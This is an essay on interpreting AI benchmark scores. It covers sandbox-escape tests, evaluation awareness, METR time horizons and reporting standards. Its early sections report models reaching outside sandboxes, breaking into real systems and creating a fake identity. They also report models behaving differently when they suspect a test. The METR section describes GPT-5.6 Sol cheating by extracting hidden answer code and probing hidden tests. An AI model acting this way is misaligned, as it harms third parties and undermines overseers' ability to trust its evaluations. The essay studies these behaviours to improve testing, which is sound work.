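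A second Anthropic test, Siren, separates the steps of a sandbox escape. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes routine jobs in weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help the agent finish. No one tells the agent to leave. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) lists the three levels of behavior the test records: reaching outside or attempting to, using what is there, and using it without any reasonable claim to permission, which Anthropic calls misaligned use.

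Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. A reporter could accurately write that the new models leave the sandbox in up to a third of cases, or that they misbehave in under 2%.

### Whether the model thinks it is being tested

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. The model may have considered this without believing it, and the 3.1% comes from a different test. But the figure raises the question of what the model would do if it were sure that nobody was testing it.

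Suppose, as the worst case, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in a share s of runs and misbehaves at rate r in the others, the test will show

observed rate = (1 − s) × r.

If the observed rate is 3.1%, r is about 78% when s = 96% (3.1%/0.04) but only 5.4% when s = 43%. The same safety score could therefore describe a model that is usually dangerous when it does not detect that it is being observed, or one that is nearly as safe as it looks.

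Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 using tools for reading the model's internal state. In 43% of transcripts, the evidence tied the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema criticizes Anthropic for publishing this share with little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behavior.

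It isn't obvious whether an agent's belief that it is in a test makes the results overstate or understate the danger. In the joint exercise, an agent agreed to create a fake identity and use it in an official application, while describing the task as an exercise and urging responsible use. If it would have refused in real life, the test overstated the danger. A model that believes nothing is real may take more liberties, but that belief can be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

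Comparing several models gives some evidence about whether suspicion explains the improvement:

| | Awareness of a test tied to a choice (audits) | Misaligned use (Siren) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 12.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 scored almost the same for awareness, but Mythos 5.1 misused outside material roughly eight or more times as often. A rise in awareness can't account for that difference. This evidence is indirect because the audits and Siren are separate tests, and two equally suspicious models may behave differently.

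Anthropic isn't certain why the newer models improved. 杨 reports that its researchers think training on boundaries probably helped, along with factors they haven't identified. The question also came up after one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access was on and the usual safeguards were off. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagreed on whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested.

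The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance, and it is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 is less inclined than Mythos 5 to take what it finds outside a weak sandbox in a test. It isn't evidence that the model is unable to do so, and it doesn't show that the model would behave as well when it is certain the situation is real. A tester could learn more by running the same scenarios with and without the clues that reveal that it is a test, and publishing both rates.

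### Severe tests and frequency estimates

A defender of these tests can reply that nobody designed them to measure how often models misbehave in everyday use, just as nobody designed crash tests to measure how often cars crash. O’Rahilly and Kaviani call their scenarios "deliberately tempting", and Anthropic stresses that the results are not frequencies in real use. A severe test is useful if it exposes a failure that the developer can fix before release, even if that failure would have been rare.

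This reply is correct, and Siren shows how useful such tests can be. Anthropic found that describing the sandbox and its rules in the model's instructions made each model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most 6 points. With clear rules, a way to report weaknesses and an automatic check on commands, Mythos 5's misaligned use fell from 25.8% to 0.1%. Both figures describe the same model, so anyone who quotes either as its rate of misbehavior must also give the test conditions.

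Testers can also use a severe test to compare models fairly, because each model faces the same scenarios. They can't use it to predict how many incidents a company should expect next year. For that, they need to count incidents in ordinary runs, and the resulting rate depends heavily on which runs they include. Anthropic found three of the four break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. It then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four break-ins, or one in 120 million, and nothing else as serious. But many of those runs would have given the model no opportunity to break into anything, and even this wider count covers mostly testing and training, not customers' use.

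A report should therefore state, next to the rate, whether it comes from a severe test or a frequency estimate. For a severe test, it should say what the testers weakened, what temptations they added and which safeguards were off. For a frequency estimate, it should say how the testers chose the runs and how many of those runs gave the model a chance to do harm.

Even a perfect score should be reported with the test's difficulty and conditions. If a model never misbehaves in 1,700 independent scenarios, its true rate of misbehavior on similar ones could still be as high as 0.18%, or 1,800 incidents in a million runs. Siren has just over 1,700 scenarios, but they are variations on 26 sandboxes and so not fully independent. After a perfect score on Siren, the true rate could therefore be even higher than 0.18%.

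## METR's time horizon: putting difficulty into the score

A tester can make difficulty the unit of the score instead of reporting it separately. METR, a research nonprofit, does this with its time horizon. If a model has a 50% time horizon of four hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, though people easily mistake it for the time an AI can work unsupervised. It adds that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR's chart of horizons against release dates became famous because it rises exponentially. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) mentions that the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law.

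### How METR calculates a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. An agent then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every run as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the agent's results:

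P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The fit estimates the agent's horizon, h, and its slope, β, which measures how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Because of the logarithm, going from one minute to two counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from four hours to eight.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the average slope, β, as roughly 0.6. For an agent with that slope and a four-hour horizon, a one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)) = 77%. For a 16-hour task it is 23%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so β · (log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal ln 4 = 1.39. The task must then be 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, which makes it about 48 minutes long.

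This agent would score 77% on a benchmark of one-hour tasks and 23% on a benchmark of 16-hour tasks, but its horizon would be four hours on both. Horizons from different benchmarks can therefore be compared without adjusting for the mix of tasks, as long as the time a task takes a human captures what makes it hard for the agent.

Readers still need to know which success rate the horizon refers to. An agent with a 50% horizon of six hours and a slope of 0.4 has a longer horizon than the first agent at 50% success, but a shorter one, 33 minutes, at 80%. METR publishes both the 50% and 80% horizons. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would be about 71 seconds for the first agent. Measuring that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

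An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon at the time was about two hours and 17 minutes. Rerunning the agent on tasks it failed would therefore produce fewer successes than if it had a 50% chance on every task.

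### The 2025 results

The original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks took people from about a second to 30 hours. For example, picking out which of four files is a shell script took three seconds, research on Wikipedia took a minute, writing a program to convert data took an hour, and making a financial simulation run faster took eight hours.

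Kwa and colleagues measured task length using more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, 272 of 558 attempts failed and so didn't count towards the task's length. The researchers had to estimate the time themselves for 21 tasks.

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Over those six years, the leading models' horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same rate.

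### A new task set and a steeper trend

In January 2026, METR (2026) removed 15 tasks, revised 53 and added 73, which brought the total to 228. The new set changed the horizons of models that had not themselves changed:

| 50% horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
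| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the original tasks and 59 times on the revised ones. Switching to the revised tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, a task's length in human hours doesn't fully describe how hard it is for AI, and a horizon should be reported with the version of the task set.

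Later estimates have been longer and less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the best model at the end of 2026, but already considered that much too low in March. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

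The analysis affects measured time horizons more as models approach the top of the scale. METR (2026) found a mistake in its curve fitting, and fixing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier models' horizons less.

### Whose hours, which harness and how many long tasks

METR times people who have the relevant skills but don't know the project, much like a new employee or a freelancer. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, contractors new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a four-hour horizon would correspond to 13 to 48 minutes of work by someone who knows the code.

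The harness seems to matter less here than in the SWE-bench experiment, where it changed scores more than the choice among three similar models did. METR switched its testing software in January and ran five models on the original tasks with both versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0. These changes are well within the intervals, though GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates with the old software. On the revised tasks, the horizons of the three models that METR ran with both versions hardly differed. But both versions came from testers trying to get good results, so the comparison doesn't show how a poor harness would affect the results. METR also uses a separate set of practice tasks to choose a suitable harness for each model, so two models' horizons may come from different harnesses.

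The biggest weakness is the shortage of long tasks. The revised set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has timed people on only five of them and relies on estimates for the other 26. A model that solves most of these tasks could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, because the set has almost no harder tasks to show where it starts to fail. Adding 50 new 32-hour tasks and having two people attempt each would take 3,200 hours, more than all the timed attempts behind the 2025 paper.

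### How cheating turned 11 hours into 270

METR checks the agents' logs for cheating, which it defines as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. It normally counts runs with cheating as failures. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

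The horizon depended on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. That gap equals about 20 months of progress at the doubling time METR measured for models since 2023. The rule on cheating also affects Sol's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 71 hours would put it far ahead.

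Each treatment has a drawback. Counting a cheating run as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving those runs out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours. Counting those runs as failures shows how often the model does the job as asked, which is what most users want to know. But the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, so this may understate its ability, which safety testers also need to know.

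METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post under a confidentiality agreement, though METR says this review changed none of its conclusions.

### Critics of the chart

One criticism is that developers could game the horizon. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original set had only 14 tasks in the range that then separated the leading models, and that many of them were cybersecurity contests. Descriptions of the tasks were public, so a developer could train a model on such contests and lengthen its horizon without making it much better at other software work. The post shows that this was possible but does not show that anyone did it.

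The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis without treating them as exact. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, because the people who gave up would probably have needed longer than those who finished. Correcting for METR's use of people new to the project would lower horizons, because an insider would finish the tasks faster.

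The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor shifts the line on the chart up or down but doesn't change its slope. Kwa and colleagues had likewise said they were more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon. But changing the tasks affected the trend more, shortening the doubling time since 2023 by 21%. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't rule out. If so, the long tasks look shorter than they should, and the true trend would be steeper.

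*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. Naam estimated METR horizons for the companies' models from another index. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. He attributes the gap to tests that a program can grade, which favor clear-cut tasks over messy ones.

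METR agrees with much of this. It says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, that agents do worse on messy tasks of the same length, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. But a 33-fold gap doesn't show that the chart is wrong for the tasks METR tested. If the companies measured tasks by the time their own experienced staff would need, the difference between insiders' and contractors' times could account for a factor of 5 to 18.

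Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of them were impossible as assigned, the agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. For the agent with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, that would cut the 80% horizon from 48 minutes to 10. Differences like these could explain the whole gap, though nobody has shown that they do. OpenAI's internal figures are still the better guide to how much of OpenAI's research AI can take over.

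### Estimating difficulty from the results

METR needs people to measure difficulty. Item response theory, a set of methods used in standardized testing, estimates it from the test results instead, together with the ability of whoever took the test. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, gives each agent an ability, A, and each task a difficulty, D:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − D)))

An agent with ability 2 has an 88% chance of succeeding on a task of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on a task of difficulty 3. Chatbot Arena's rating formula has the same form, with a second chatbot in place of the task. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. An agent that solves half of a hard set gets a higher ability than one that solves half of an easy set, if enough agents have attempted tasks from both sets to compare the sets' difficulty.

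The method doesn't require timing people on the tasks, but its numbers have no natural unit. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. A reader therefore can't interpret an ability of 2 without knowing the other values, whereas most people have some idea of what four hours of work is.

Nguyen and Fithian combined the two approaches. They estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models, then fitted a curve that converts the time a task takes people into its difficulty for AI. METR's formula assumes that this curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The fitted curve was close to straight in most places but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people half an hour was only slightly harder for AI than one that takes them two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore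 much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check the new curve, they divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. The curve did better than a straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. It moved some horizons outside METR's 95% intervals, mainly those of older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

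Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they rescaled their estimates of ability, the results almost matched METR's original chart, and came closer to it than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore represent ability well even where the hours it gives are wrong. They also warn that nobody knows how human time relates to AI difficulty beyond the longest current tasks, where the curve could flatten again or steepen.

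### Indices that combine benchmarks

Item response theory can also combine different benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates one number per model from many tests. The index can cover far more subjects than METR's tasks because nobody has to time people on its questions, but Nguyen and Fithian note that its points are harder to interpret than hours.

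This matters when people use the index to measure the speed of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports on a METR study of Anthropic from November 2026. It found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast on the index since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. An index can rank models as long as it puts them in the right order, but to show that the speed of progress has doubled, a point gained at the top of the scale must also represent as much progress as a point gained lower down. The flat stretch in METR's data shows that this condition can fail even for a scale with a familiar unit.

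The same mathematics can separate a model's ability from the effect of its harness. A tester can replace the single ability A with the sum of two numbers, one for the model and one for the harness, and estimate both from models that have run in several harnesses. But this sum assumes that a harness helps every model equally. That was not true in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's web-browsing results, where Claude models did better in one harness and OpenAI's models did better in another. Describing that difference takes an extra number for each pairing of model and harness, and those numbers don't help predict results for an untested pairing.

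### Why one difficulty scale is not enough

The time horizon and the Rasch model both arrange all tasks in one order from easy to hard. Suppose one agent solves 90% of coding tasks and 20% of writing tasks, and another agent's scores are the reverse. Writing is harder for the first agent and coding is harder for the second, so no single order fits both. The Rasch model fits these results best by giving the agents equal ability and the tasks equal difficulty. It then predicts a 55% success rate for both agents on both kinds of task, which is wrong by 35 points in all four cases.

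A richer model gives each agent two abilities, A₁ and A₂, and gives each task two weights, u and v, for how much it calls on each:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u·A₁ + v·A₂ − D)))

This can describe both agents correctly, but it no longer gives an overall ranking, because which agent is better depends on how much coding and writing someone needs done. It also takes more data to fit, and the fitted abilities may not be as recognizable as coding or writing.

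On METR's software tasks, a single difficulty scale worked fairly well. Models tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73, and human time explained roughly 80% of the variation in average success rates. The scale works less well elsewhere. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main comparison of fields if more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25. With a slope of 0.25, an agent with a four-hour horizon would succeed on 62% of one-hour tasks and 38% of 16-hour tasks, so human time only weakly predicts whether the agent will succeed. METR found a relationship this weak for tasks that involve understanding videos.

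In November 2026, METR published a new version of the test with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, the models kept improving exponentially at some tasks but were weaker at those that need judgment. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

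## Rules for reporting a score with its context

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, noticed that it gave Meta's LLaMA 65B a score of about 49% on the MMLU exam, while Meta's own paper reported about 64%. A reply in the discussion thread, *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, pointed out that Meta's paper mentioned custom prompts without disclosing them. Hugging Face, which runs the leaderboard, then tested several models on the exam with three testing programs. Its *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces most of the gap to how each program determined which answer a model had chosen.

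### Three ways to mark the same exam

MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Three programs ran the test: the original from the exam's creators at Berkeley, Stanford's HELM, and EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, which the leaderboard used. All three showed the model five solved examples before each question, and their prompts were almost the same. HELM and the Harness put "Question:" before the question, and the Harness also added "Choices:" and left out the line that names the subject.

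The bigger difference was in how they picked the answer. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and each program used those probabilities differently:

- The original program compared only the letters A, B, C and D. If the correct letter was the likeliest of the four, the model got the point, even if it would really have continued with some other word.
- HELM gave the point only if the model actually produced the correct letter.
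- EleutherAI's program compared the four complete answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it.

The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens can penalize long answers. Three tokens with a probability of 50% each give 12.5%, while six tokens with 60% each give only 4.7%. A tester can correct for length, but that choice also affects the score.

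| MMLU score | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA 65B scored 7.8 points higher than Falcon 40B with the original program and 3.9 points lower with EleutherAI's. EleutherAI's program raised GPT-NeoX's score by about 7 points, from close to the 25% expected from guessing, and lowered LLaMA 65B's by 15, so no fixed correction could convert one program's scores into another's. EleutherAI's contributors later changed their program to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning the whole leaderboard.

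### Keeping both results

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for test results and a public database to hold them. By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. A record shows who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the metric means. It can also link to the model's answer to every question.

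The database keeps both LLaMA 65B scores, 63.7% and 48.8%, as valid records, each with the name of its testing program. If someone submits a third score without naming the program, the software issues a warning, accepts the record and marks the field as missing, so anyone who needs that information can filter the record out. The database doesn't label one score as correct, which seems wise, since all three programs were defensible.

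A metric's name can be as ambiguous as a benchmark's. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. One program reported a perplexity of 5.47 for Llama-2-7B and another reported 8.79, although the model's total prediction error, L, was the same. The first program calculated e^(L/number of tokens) and the second e^(L/number of words). The text had about 1.28 tokens per word, which accounts for the whole difference.

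Saved answers can expose problems that no form would cover. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks with published HELM results. On one benchmark, the old and new runs each had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers, but none of the questions matched, because a newer version of a data-processing library had reordered the rows before the program drew its sample. On another, the model Pythia officially scored zero because its answers began with a line break, which the program treated as the end of the answer.

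### What hardware testers learned

Computer makers had similar disputes decades earlier, when they advertised speeds measured on small programs they had chosen themselves. In 1988 a group of them founded SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, to agree on common test programs. SPEC's rules require a published result to list the hardware, the operating system, the compiler (which translates a program into machine instructions) and the compiler's settings, so that others can reproduce the result.

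A standard set of test programs didn't by itself stop computer makers from gaming the scores. One early SPEC program, matrix300, spent nearly all its time on a single line of code. Compiler writers found a way to speed up that line, and scores on matrix300 rose several-fold, far more than on most programs. SPEC dropped it from the next version. Makers also searched for the best compiler settings for each test program separately, which few customers would do. SPEC's processor tests therefore require a "base" score, which uses the same settings for all programs in a given language, and allow a "peak" score, which can use different settings for each program.

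MLPerf, which began in 2018, applies a similar idea to the speed of AI hardware. In the closed division, everyone runs an equivalent model under the same rules and must reach a set level of accuracy, so a chip maker can't look fast by running a smaller model or accepting less accurate answers. In the open division, entrants can change the model but must perform the same task. The rules also forbid storing answers for reuse and writing software that recognizes the benchmark.

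Disclosure also helped SPEC invalidate results that its rules had failed to prevent. In 2024, SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler contained an optimization aimed narrowly at one of SPEC's test programs. More than 2,600 published results had used that compiler, and SPEC could identify them because each result listed its compiler.

### The proposals for AI, field by field

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell et al., *Science*, 2023) makes two main recommendations. Testers should break results down by task features that affect performance, such as difficulty, and they should publish the result on every individual task. The breakdown gives readers the shares, w_d, and success rates, p_d, that they need to reweight a score using the weighted-average formula.

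The Harness Card from Zhang and colleagues covers the conditions of a test but not the difficulty of its tasks. It has seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. Under these, a tester describes such things as step and time limits, network access, how the agent summarizes old material, when it retries or stops, how it checks its work and what needs human approval.

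*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines information about the benchmark, the model and the test run. The system traces a score to the exact part of the benchmark it came from. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" refers to the advanced section of a version called MATH-500. Each card shows, without giving grades, whether outsiders have the settings they need to repeat the test, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the score and whether other reports differ.

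NIST, the US standards institute, published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. The draft describes three parts of an evaluation: choosing a benchmark to suit the purpose, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organizations that test AI systems. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) recommends that the draft also acknowledge the non-technical people who use the results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose testers come from nine countries and the European Union, built on the draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

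The table shows what each proposal mainly asks for:

| | Burnell and colleagues | Harness Card | Evaluation Cards | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Results by difficulty | – | Results by part of the benchmark | A difficulty range that suits the purpose |
| Conditions | – | Detailed harness settings | Model settings, plus harness and limits for agents | The full test procedure |
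| Individual results | The result on every task | Logs that others can audit | A link to saved answers, if available | A sample of automatic grades checked by people |
| Earlier attempts | – | – | A link to a plan published in advance | A record of each revision and its effect |

A reader needs at least the first two proposals to correct for both the tasks and the conditions. Readers of Chatbot Arena did not know how many versions a company tried before it published one. The International Network's record of revisions comes closest to providing that information.

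The network also distinguishes between grading answers and producing them. Testers should always grade every model's answers by the same criteria, but whether they should also use the same prompts depends on what they want to find out. To learn the most a model can do, they may need to adapt the prompt to it, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about the model's ability.

### How often testers report these things

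For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, and 53.4% gave some evidence that it did so. Only 16.0% compared results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, which help readers judge whether one model's lead was just luck. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately, but 16% is low enough that this hardly matters.

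Published scores usually lack their test settings. Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric for the minimum information needed to repeat the test. For ordinary benchmarks, this was only the temperature, which controls the randomness of the answers, and the maximum answer length. At least one required item was missing in 96.5% of cases. For agent benchmarks, the evaluation plan and the limits were missing every time. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

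These figures probably make developers look more secretive than they are. Much of the data comes from leaderboards and other summaries, so the database may omit settings that a developer described in a separate document. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) reports that Google and Meta both published such documents with their model releases in September 2026. But these documents don't help a reader who sees only a table of scores.

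Marie found the MMLU problem again in that month's announcements. On AutomationBench, a test for agents, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. Opus 5 led in both tables, but anyone who compared its score from Anthropic's table with Sol's from Meta's would have put Sol about 20 points ahead.

Such disagreements are rarely visible, because 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs in Reuel and colleagues' data had results from only one source. When several organizations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the cards' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold ignores sampling error.

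### The smallest useful report

Take the claim "GLM-5.1 scores 65.5% on SWE-bench Verified". The number is real and comes from the experiment behind the Harness Card, which described its methods unusually well. This is roughly the least a reader would need in order to compare it with another score:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | GLM-5.1 through Z.ai's own service, default settings, output limit of 4,096 tokens |
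| Tester | Outside researchers |
| Tasks | 100 of the 500, sampled to keep a similar mix of difficulty |
| Difficulty, by a programmer's time | 39 under 15 minutes, 52 up to an hour, 8 up to four hours, 1 longer |
| Success at each difficulty | Not published |
| Metric | Share solved in one attempt, average of two runs (66% and 65%) |
| Harness | The "full" harness, with its settings attached |
| Limits | 50 steps per task, 120 seconds per step |
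| Margin of error | About 9 points either way |
| Cost | $21.39 in model fees |
| Earlier attempts | Two "final" runs, with no count of earlier ones |

A reader of this report can see that GPT-5.4's 63.5% in the same harness is too close to GLM-5.1's score to tell which model is better. Comparing scores from different harnesses requires more caution, because GLM-5.1 scored only 52.5% in the minimal harness.

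The missing success rates matter when the other test has a different mix of short, medium and long tasks. Suppose GLM-5.1 solved 31 of the 39 shortest tasks, an average of 31.5 of the next 52, and 3 of the 9 longest, which would give the published 65.5%. On a test with equal numbers of each, the same success rates would give (79.5% + 60.6% + 33.3%)/3 = 57.8%. But the rate for long tasks would have a margin of error of about 31 points, so even with a complete report, readers couldn't predict the model's score on a test made up mainly of long tasks.

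A journalist could report most of this in one sentence: "The model scored 65.5%, plus or minus 9 percentage points, on 100 repairs that mostly take a programmer under an hour, in one attempt with the researchers' own harness."

### Objections to disclosure

Filling in the table takes little work, because most of the entries already exist in the tester's files. But Reuel and colleagues note that developers have historically not adopted documentation they must complete by hand, so their system fills in cards automatically from existing sources. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026), a proposal for reporting tests of AI explanations, suggests letting a language model draft the factual entries and leaving the judgments to the authors.

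Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating every test in their database would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model and $368,000 with an expensive one. Both figures assume short questions and answers, so agent tests would cost far more. This expense is also a reason to document results well, since others may then not need to repeat the tests.

Trade secrets are a more serious objection. Companies compete on their harnesses, and a full description might save a rival months of work. However, the limits, the number of attempts, the cost and the list of tools reveal much less than the instructions and code. Computer makers accepted a similar compromise when they published their compiler settings but not the compiler's source code. If anyone can buy the harness, its version number lets others repeat the test without seeing its instructions or code. A company that won't disclose even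 its limits can still publish a score, but readers shouldn't use it to rank models.

Some readers reasonably want a single number. All the policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that people in their field need clear conclusions because they have little time for technical details. Evaluation Cards therefore open in a plain-language view, which might include the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Researchers can still see the detailed settings. A single number is fine if its most important conditions stay with it when people copy it, so those conditions belong in the same sentence as the number, not in a footnote.

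Disclosure might also help people game a test. That is a good reason to hide the questions and answers but a poor one to hide the conditions, because an agent can't learn a benchmark's answers from its step limit. NIST has started a program that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Hiding the questions conflicts with Burnell and colleagues' request for the result on every task, especially if testers publish the model's answers too. A tester can avoid most of this conflict by publishing only each task's ID number and difficulty, and whether the model passed.

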